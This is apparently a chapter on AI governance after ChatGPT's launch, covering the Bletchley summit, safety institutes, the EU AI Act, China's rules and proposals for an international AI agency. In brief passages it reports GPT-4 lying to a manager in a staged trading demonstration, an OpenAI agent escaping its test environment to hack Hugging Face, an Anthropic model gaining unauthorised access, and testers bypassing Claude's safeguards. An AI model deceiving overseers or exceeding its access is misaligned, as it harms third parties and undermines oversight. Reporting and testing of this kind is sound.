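The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with company heads, academics and civil society groups. Vice President Kamala Harris led the American delegation, two days after Biden signed his executive order. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology.

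Some Conservative politicians had opposed inviting China. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government had decided early on that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible without China. By most measures, China was the second-largest AI power. Leaving it out would also have strengthened American senators' argument in May that no one could safely slow down while rivals kept going.

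The Chinese were easier to persuade than the organisers had expected. Clifford travelled to Beijing before the summit and found researchers there discussing the same dangers as Western researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves or help make biological or nuclear weapons. He thought the timing had helped. American chip controls had left China feeling behind in 2023, and he doubted that even a modest agreement would have been possible six months later, when Chinese companies had regained their confidence.

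Press reports are less clear about how fully China took part. Quartz reported that China did not attend the second day. Clifford told MPs that two meetings ran in parallel that day and that the Chinese minister attended the one open to all 28 countries. In the other, Sunak and a smaller group of governments agreed with companies on testing models for threats to national security. The organisers had never meant to include China in that meeting. Clifford said that Chinese and Western AI companies operated in separate markets, and that Britain and its allies did not cooperate with China on security.

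Getting the two largest AI powers to sign the same statement was still hard. In *When Rishi met Elon*, Bradley reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it "a major achievement in itself".

### The Bletchley Declaration

All 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused it or its developers failed to make it do what people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also listed bias, threats to privacy and other harms to society. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. Clifford called the declaration the first shared statement of what frontier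 AI is and what its risks are.

The declaration sets no limit on how capable a model may become and imposes no licences, inspections or penalties. The signatories encouraged, but did not require, companies to be open about how they would monitor dangerous abilities. They accepted that each country might regulate differently. They did not mention extinction, although that was the subject of the statement that had so alarmed Sunak in May. When an MP asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford replied that it expressed "the sense of the countries" and was not a treaty.

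At Bletchley, governments that distrusted each other acknowledged a common danger, but none offered to give anything up. The organisers had expected little more. Clifford distinguished a "thin" global agreement, which would at least keep China and the West talking, from a "thick" one among Western countries that already trusted each other. The Franck committee of 1945, by contrast, had hoped to start with countries that distrusted each other.

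### Testing, the institute and the scientific report

The more substantial agreement was about testing. Nine companies attended the meeting on the second day: the seven that had made promises to the White House in July, the French start-up Mistral, and Elon Musk's AI company. They agreed to let governments test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments were the G7 countries and a few others, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

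Clifford gave MPs two reasons for involving governments. First, private companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. Second, OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but could do so only because it had no serious competitor at the time. After ChatGPT's success, a company would lose customers with every month it spent testing. The deal addressed a problem that the launch had made worse, but Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

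The British government had renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and now turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, said its £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade. Ritchie and colleagues quote the institute's purpose as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

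Earlier negotiations had shown how much the institute would depend on the companies' goodwill. In June Sunak had announced "early or priority access" to the three leading laboratories' models before anyone had settled what that meant. According to TIME, officials first asked for the model weights, the laboratories' most valuable property, and the laboratories refused. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request.

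AI companies could watch the tests and perhaps adjust their models to pass, so they agreed not to keep logs. The testers also kept classified information out of their questions. They could ask for detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model able to help with one could probably help with the other.

The governments also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists summarise research for governments without making policy. Each of the 28 countries would nominate an expert, preferably an academic without large commercial interests. The panel published an interim version in May 2024, the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. The reports gave governments a shared reference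 on a subject that most of them lacked the staff to study. The panel chooses which evidence to include, but its findings are harder to dismiss than a company's presentation because many countries appoint its members.

### The demonstrations for delegates

The British organisers also prepared demonstrations of risk. Mian told MPs that the taskforce had opened each of the summit's round-table discussions on risk by presenting its early findings on subjects including misuse and whether AI systems can act independently of the people controlling them. Apollo Research, a London start-up working with the taskforce, showed GPT-4 playing a stock trader in a simulated company. The model traded on an illegal tip and then lied to its manager about the reason.

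Clifford described a demonstration about bias in which researchers changed the hints they gave a model about the social class of the person asking for advice. The model gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested that the person was working class.

These were staged demonstrations, and they came closer to the Franck proposal than anything else governments did that year, because representatives of rival powers attended and the host wanted international cooperation. They also showed behavior that a delegate trying ChatGPT at home would probably not have discovered. Few people would think to ask the same question twice while posing as members of different social classes, or to give a chatbot a job and a reason to cheat.

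There is very little evidence that the presentations changed anyone's mind. Clifford said that most observers in the room felt developers needed to deal with the bias problem in the next generation of models. Mian said the findings had "animated" the discussions. Both men had helped organise the summit, and Mian admitted that much of the research had not yet been peer reviewed. When an MP asked whether the committee could see the presentations, he promised only to respond later.

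Given the timing, the demonstrations are unlikely to have had a large effect on the agreements. Diplomats had negotiated the declaration's text in advance, and the UK government (2023) announced it on the first day, while talks were still under way. Companies had been discussing access to their models since May. The demonstrations may have made delegates take the later work more seriously, but nobody appears to have recorded the delegates' views before and after.

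### Criticism and the organisers' reply

Before the summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity. They said Sunak had shut out the workers and communities that AI was already affecting, and had given big technology companies too much influence. The AI Now Institute later complained more broadly that fears of future catastrophe in 2023 often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing and from enforcing existing laws.

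Mian answered that press reports had "massively oversold" the division between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. Civil society organisations had attended, and the government had published their names. Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks, because the models that worried him were due within a year. He cited the demonstration about social class as proof that the organisers had not excluded bias.

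They were right that bias was on the agenda. But the summit's main practical commitment, the companies' agreement on testing, covered only extreme future risks and not the present harms that were discussed. The critics' point about influence also has some merit, because the heads of three laboratories had discussed a summit with Sunak before he announced it.

Others complained that Britain was doing too little at home. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of grave dangers and then declined to act. The MPs questioning Clifford and Mian made a similar point. Their chairman, Greg Clark, compared the Biden administration's detailed instructions to federal agencies with Britain's voluntary standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, which had produced six reports in about a year. Tracey Crouch asked why the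 government had not introduced an AI bill. Mian replied that it had not yet seen evidence that regulators needed more powers.

That answer dealt with everyday uses of AI, but it did not explain why the developers of frontier models, whom no regulator clearly oversaw, should face no legal duties at all. Sunak said the government needed to understand the technology first. That was a fair reason to build the institute, but a weaker one for letting companies ignore it.

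Outside assessments of the summit were fairly favourable. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* mocked Sunak's public interview with Musk and accepted that great powers and rich companies had dominated, but judged the summit "a very good idea" and on the whole well executed. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* pointed out that concrete announcements had been far from certain beforehand.

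### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two summits on the understanding that they would be about AI safety. The series soon moved away from that subject.

| Summit | Official name | Main result | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on frontier risks; agreement on testing | Both signed the declaration |
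| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks | The United States signed the governments' declaration; China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; the United States did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Both endorsed it |

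Of the later summits, the one in Seoul stayed closest to Bletchley's focus. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, promised to set out how they would keep the risks from their most capable models tolerable. Some of the companies had already published such frameworks, and the new promises were voluntary too.

Governments that had founded safety institutes also agreed to work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had ten member institutes just before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to a speech published by Britain's AI Security Institute. Testers could use the network to compare methods and run joint exercises, but it had no authority over companies. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,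 Evaluation and Science.

At the Paris summit, fifteen months after Bletchley, the French hosts gave much more attention to investment, jobs and public benefit. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the declaration, which China accepted. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused, saying the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

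India, which hosted the next summit, focused on development and wider access to AI. Sunak also attended, and Elliott describes him and the British minister David Lammy promoting Britain to an audience of AI leaders.

### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and its chair, Hogarth, maintained that security had been the focus from the start. But Fortune (2025) reported that Sunak had given the institute the tasks of studying public opinion and social bias, and that it had worked on both and invited grant applications on them. The institute's demonstration about social class at Bletchley had supposedly convinced most of its audience, but just over a year later the subject was no longer in the institute's remit.

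The institute's technical work has proved more durable. TIME reported that by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public release. One of these was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which testers found no significant new risks. The institute and its American counterpart also jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found that users could routinely get around its safeguards. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that testing could not yet rule out every danger, and that a purely voluntary system made it hard for the institute to avoid relying on the laboratories' goodwill. The institute often did not publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them.

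The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found that Labour had not introduced them by mid-2025, and suggest that it may have feared losing foreign investment, particularly from America. In 2026 Elliott wrote that Labour had largely kept to Sunak's hands-off approach. That year Anthropic sent its Mythos model to the institute for evaluation, which was still voluntary.

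Sunak now has paid advisory jobs with Anthropic and Microsoft. In late 2025 he said in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were cooperating well with the testers in London. Clifford has joined Anthropic to run its international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* treats his move as a sign of American companies' hold over British politics. Sunak's jobs give him a financial interest in the voluntary system he set up. However, the two men's later jobs do not show that Anthropic influenced them in 2023, and Sunak had opposed rushing to regulate before he took his.

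Sunak told Elliott that as prime minister he should have spoken to the country more about the changes AI would bring.

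## The European Union and China: rules already being written

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union had been working on a general AI law for 19 months, and China had finished a narrower set of rules five days earlier. Both had officials working on AI and a text they could amend or extend, while Congress had no general AI bill to build on. Both later adopted binding rules that cover chatbots, but the launch affected their rules differently.

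### A gap Europeans had already noticed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had designed its AI Act around what people use AI for, which left no obvious place for a model that can screen job applicants in one product and write birthday poems in another. Its 108-page proposal of April 2021 used the word "chatbot" only once, according to Coulter and Mukherjee in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*.

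The Commission proposes EU laws, but the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, and the elected Parliament must both agree to them. Each adopts its own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in talks called the trilogue.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) gives the usual account that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) calls this incomplete. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He recalls that the institute and others pointed out the Act's gap on general-purpose AI during a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France pursued the idea after taking over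 the chair in 2022.

The Council published its version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so it had hardly any time to take ChatGPT into account. The text included a new section on general-purpose AI, which *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as putting such systems on the same level as high-risk ones. The ministers agreed that general-purpose AI needed rules but left the Commission to decide the difficult details later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes this delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duty to comply to fall on the businesses that build products with their models.

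### Parliament's eleven days

Two members, Dragoș Tudorache of Romania and Brando Benifei of Italy, led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. In February 2023 Tudorache said, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," and told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth.

Others in Parliament wanted to go much further. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, described a last-minute suggestion early that year to classify AI-generated text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for a person's. By March Tudorache and Benifei were themselves proposing to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk when they wrote complex texts without human oversight. This would have applied duties designed for software that makes hiring decisions to a chatbot writing a poem.

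Parliament's negotiators settled on a different approach in April. Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four of the lawmakers, report that a small group worked it out in 11 days. In an open letter on 17 April, the dozen members drafting the law partly agreed with the call for a pause and asked world leaders to hold a summit. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that developers of generative AI disclose any copyrighted material they had used for training. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted companies to ask the owners' permission first, but his colleagues thought this would hobble the industry. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said there had been calls to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk, and praised the compromise for doing neither.

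Parliament adopted its position in June. Under it, developers of any foundation model would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to check their training data for bias, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would have to guard against illegal output and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

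Tudorache's change of position between February and April is the best evidence that ChatGPT affected the law. Coulter and Mukherjee attribute the change to the pause letter and to the chatbot's runaway popularity, which led Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, and others to call for regulation. Hands-on experience explains less of the change, because people can't tell from using a chatbot which books its developer trained it on. Copyright was also already the subject of a public dispute, since the photo agency Getty Images was suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion.

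### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

The duties Parliament proposed for foundation models became one of the last obstacles in the trilogue. In October 2023 Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that they were meant for "apex models" such as ChatGPT and Bard. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed such binding rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, in which developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them.

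Fortune (2023) reports that the French and German governments thought the rules would needlessly handicap local firms, naming Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's founders set it up in April 2023, during the investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release, so the release had helped to create one of the companies that the governments were now trying to protect from the rules.

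The dispute interrupted the negotiations, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), an interview with Daniel Privitera, who runs a German centre that studies AI risks. Privitera argued for limiting strict rules to the strongest models. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue still open and said, "There are strong forces at play here."

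### The two tiers

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept binding duties for every general-purpose model, as Parliament wanted, but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models.

| Type of model | What its developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation; inform businesses that build on the model; have a policy for complying with copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
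| Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the training summary |
| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the basic duties, plus evaluations, tests that try to make the model misbehave, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. The older model behind the first ChatGPT probably falls below both, but it would still have had to meet the Act's basic duties.

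Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the main author of the original draft, told the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS that without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed." TVBS traces the idea of systemic risk to later events: the pause letter and the order Biden signed less than six weeks before the deal.

Taken literally, Mazzini's claim is too strong, because the Council's version already had a section on general-purpose AI. But that section postponed the details, and in February Tudorache was still planning to leave generative AI mostly alone. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have included a vague provision for the Commission to fill in later, rather than separate duties with a computing threshold. Uuk makes a similar point, writing that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore".

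Uuk and Mazzini disagree more about whether the change was an improvement. Uuk, whose institute campaigned for the rules, sees a legislature adapting its law to new technology. Mazzini complained of "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" in a 2025 interview, summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* He said lawmakers wanted to pass something before their terms ended in spring 2024, so they attached a new section to a nearly finished law without rethinking its categories. He now doubts that governments should regulate AI technology as such. A separate law would have allowed more care, but lawmakers would have had to start from the beginning, after the attention that produced the duties had begun to fade.

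### Italy's block

The AI Act could not be used against ChatGPT in spring 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, instead used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. This was the only direct regulatory action in that period to force the chatbot offline.

On 30 March, ten days after the bug that exposed the titles of other users' conversations, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (Kikuchi, 2024) recounts that the Garante accused OpenAI of collecting personal data unlawfully and failing to keep unsuitable material from minors, and that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer information about its use of data, and a form for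 people to opt out of having their data used to train models.

The case against OpenAI went on for another three years. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the judges ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land, the fine had been the only one imposed by any regulator under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product.

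The block nevertheless led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, faster than any other government action of 2023. The Garante already had a law to apply and could point to people whose data had leaked, so the incident was a focusing event even in Thomas Birkland's narrow sense. But its objections concerned privacy and children, and would also have applied to a much less capable chatbot.

### The Act by December 2026

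Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act became law that summer. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. To help developers comply, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand companies, researchers and others had helped draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

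For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and take a model off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a company can also be punished for refusing a request for information. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

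The EU has delayed much of the original law. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply. It postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and until 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The rules on hiring software, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will therefore apply more than two years after the rules on general-purpose models, which it had not planned.

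The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Parliament asked for the ban after a series of scandals during the talks. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, compares this with ChatGPT's effect on the original negotiations.

The first test of the new powers involves OpenAI, but not ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, drawing on Euronews reporting). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act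 covers models that are still in testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal cases that month or in January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### China's draft and its softening

China's deep synthesis rules already covered software that generates text, so they formally applied to chatbots like ChatGPT, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, decided they were not enough. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that officials had written the rules mainly to deal with deepfakes. Labeling, which can warn viewers that a video is fake, does less to address the problems of machine-written text. The rules also left out services that did not run over the internet.

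The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the same month the European Parliament was rewriting its text. Developers would have to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is close to impossible when the data comes from millions of websites. Their models' output would have to be "true and accurate", although no developer knew how to stop a language model from making things up. The output would also have to "embody the Core Socialist Values" (Zhang, 2023, *China’s New AI Regulations*) and could not incite subversion or undermine national unity.

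Chinese scholars held meetings and published articles proposing changes to the draft rules. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The CAC and six other bodies issued the final Interim Measures in July, and they took effect on 15 August. The draft would have required developers to "ensure" that their data was true, but the final version only required them to "employ effective measures" to improve it, according to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The measures covered chatbots open to the public in China and exempted research and products for use abroad. Fortune (2023) reported that Baidu and Alibaba had not yet released their tools to the public, and that experts thought the companies were waiting for the final rules.

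Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the softening partly to ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. But China had other reasons to regulate its companies lightly. Economic growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the American chip controls of October 2022 looked as if they might cripple Chinese AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the measures second, after the CAC. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan took the title of an analysis from a Communist Party slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

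The final rules remained strict in practice. Developers had to file their models in a government registry, and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how officials turned this into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they considered a model safe. A draft standard from October 2023 required that less than 4% of any training dataset be objectionable and that a model's answers to politically or socially sensitive questions be acceptable more than 90% of the time. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. China came closer than the United States to the licensing that Altman had requested in the Senate, but its officials mainly checked what chatbots said about politics and society, whereas he had wanted tests for dangerous abilities.

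China later postponed its plans for a general AI law and kept adding narrower rules, such as a requirement from September 2025 to label AI-generated content. The Carnegie study argues that Chinese leaders loosen their control of technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. It reports early signs of tightening after the start-up DeepSeek caught up with the leading American models in January 2025. The pattern fits the events of 2023 well, though the study identifies only four periods since 2017, and several pressures changed at once in late 2022.

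### How ChatGPT reached China

OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and people there needed workarounds to use it, such as a foreign phone number and software that hid their location. Sheehan writes that ChatGPT still impressed many people in the party and the government. Some may have tried it, and others may have only read about it.

News alone could have alerted the regulators, since ChatGPT was a sensation in China too. DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* notes that Chinese companies were also scrambling to offer similar products when the draft rules appeared. Alibaba presented its chatbot on the day the CAC published the draft. The CAC needed to regulate these domestic chatbots rather than ChatGPT, which was not legally on the market. Rivalry with the United States best explains why the final rules were milder than the draft. Hands-on experience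 of ChatGPT was probably the least important of these influences, so the launch could affect a government even if its officials and citizens did not use the product.

The same rivalry limited the rules in Europe, where France and Germany were also afraid of falling behind. It had more influence in China because the whole government there wanted to catch up, while the European Parliament could hold out for binding duties. The Franck committee had feared that a demonstration would spur on competitors in this way. After ChatGPT's release, both governments wanted to control this kind of product without losing the industry.

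ChatGPT's launch did not change the main aims of AI regulation in the EU or China. The EU kept its system of rules for particular uses, and China still gave priority to controlling information. Neither made its rules depend on what the other did, so their rules did nothing about the problem of mutual trust, which the Franck committee had hoped an international agreement would solve.

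## Calls for an international AI agency

The Franck committee wanted a demonstration because it might lead to an international agreement with inspectors and real controls. Calls for something similar soon followed ChatGPT's release. Between May and October 2023, OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General and the G7 governments all proposed ways to oversee AI internationally, and the UN Security Council debated the subject for the first time. By December 2026 these efforts had produced a scientific panel, an annual conference and a voluntary code, but no global body could inspect an AI developer or forbid it to release a model.

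### OpenAI's proposal

Six days after his Senate testimony, Sam Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought that within ten years AI systems might outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that, given the "possibility of existential risk", the world could not wait for harm before acting, and would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects countries to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

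OpenAI's proposed agency would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. OpenAI also suggested a collective limit on how much the most capable systems could improve each year. Companies could adopt parts of the plan voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make those parts law.

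This authority would have been stronger than the IAEA, the agency it was named after. The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council but cannot punish them itself, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open to inspectors only the civilian sites they choose. An exact copy for AI might therefore have exempted the United States and China, the two countries that mattered most. Watson rejected the comparison a month later in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. The agency does have serious failures on its record, including in North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

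The proposal also said that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. But an authority would need much of the same surveillance to find every large project it was meant to regulate. The hope was that tracking computing power and electricity use would make this manageable, and it might, as long as the most capable models need enormous data centres.

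OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. It asked for no licences or audits for models well below the threshold, so its proposal would not have affected ChatGPT. The company also did not offer to hold back its own research until an agency existed, whereas Franck's committee had wanted the United States to offer to renounce the bomb.

### The Secretary-General and the Security Council

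António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea of an international AI agency on 12 June. He told reporters that the alarm over generative AI was "deafening", and loudest from the people who had developed it. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he liked the IAEA model because the agency had a lot of expertise and some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such a body. Altman had recently met the UN's senior managers, and Guterres said it wasn't clear what some developers meant when they asked for regulation.

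Britain, which held the Security Council's presidency in July, called a meeting on AI for 18 July. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as part of the British campaign that led to the Bletchley summit. Britain had asked for a discussion, and the members adopted nothing, although the Council can impose binding measures.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. He said that printed books took half a century to spread across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run any monitoring they agreed on. He named three possible models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization,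 which sets technical standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These organizations have very different powers, and the UN eventually created a body similar to the climate panel, the weakest of the three.

The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records the other speakers' statements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said governments could not leave AI to private companies and needed reliable ways to test it. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister joked that only humans had written his speech, then called for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI. Ghana's ambassador compared AI to the atomic bomb, saying that one country's pursuit of dominance had only led others to work equally hard to cancel its advantage, much as the Franck committee had predicted.

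### The Hiroshima process and the advisory body

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima in May 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process. They said they needed to assess generative AI because it was spreading quickly and raising problems in many countries. On 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code asks companies to test their models for serious risks, guard them against theft, report their limits and help people recognise AI-generated content.

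Companies decide for themselves whether to follow the G7's code of conduct. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. The G7, which does not include China, never proposed an inspectorate.

Guterres announced his advisory body on 26 October, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It could only make recommendations, and he described it to the Security Council as a first step. He had told reporters in June that a summit should follow "serious work", and that states and international organisations struggled to match the technical knowledge of the large technology companies.

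The UN advisory body delivered its final report in September 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI's proposal. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The body considered an international agency but did not recommend one yet. Its members wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, countries might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

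### What existed by December 2026

The UN General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on non-military AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March, the United States led a resolution encouraging safe and trustworthy AI for development. In July, China led one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In September 2024, member states promised in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They created both by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

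The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals. The United States voted against their appointment by the Assembly in February 2026. When the panel released its first report in July, it warned that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules for AI, but may miss their chance if they wait until the evidence is conclusive (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This is also the usual argument for a demonstration, which is supposed to supply convincing evidence before the damage occurs.

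The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva a few days later. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Guterres said in remarks carried by allAfrica (2026) that 111 of those countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

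| Body or process | What it does | Can it inspect a developer's models? | Can it forbid a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses research for all governments | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings governments and others together once a year | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Publishes companies' reports on a voluntary code | No | No |
| Network of national testing institutes | Compares methods and runs joint tests | Only if the developer agrees | No |
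| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

The only body in the table with real powers belongs to a single market, and it enforces EU law rather than an international agreement.

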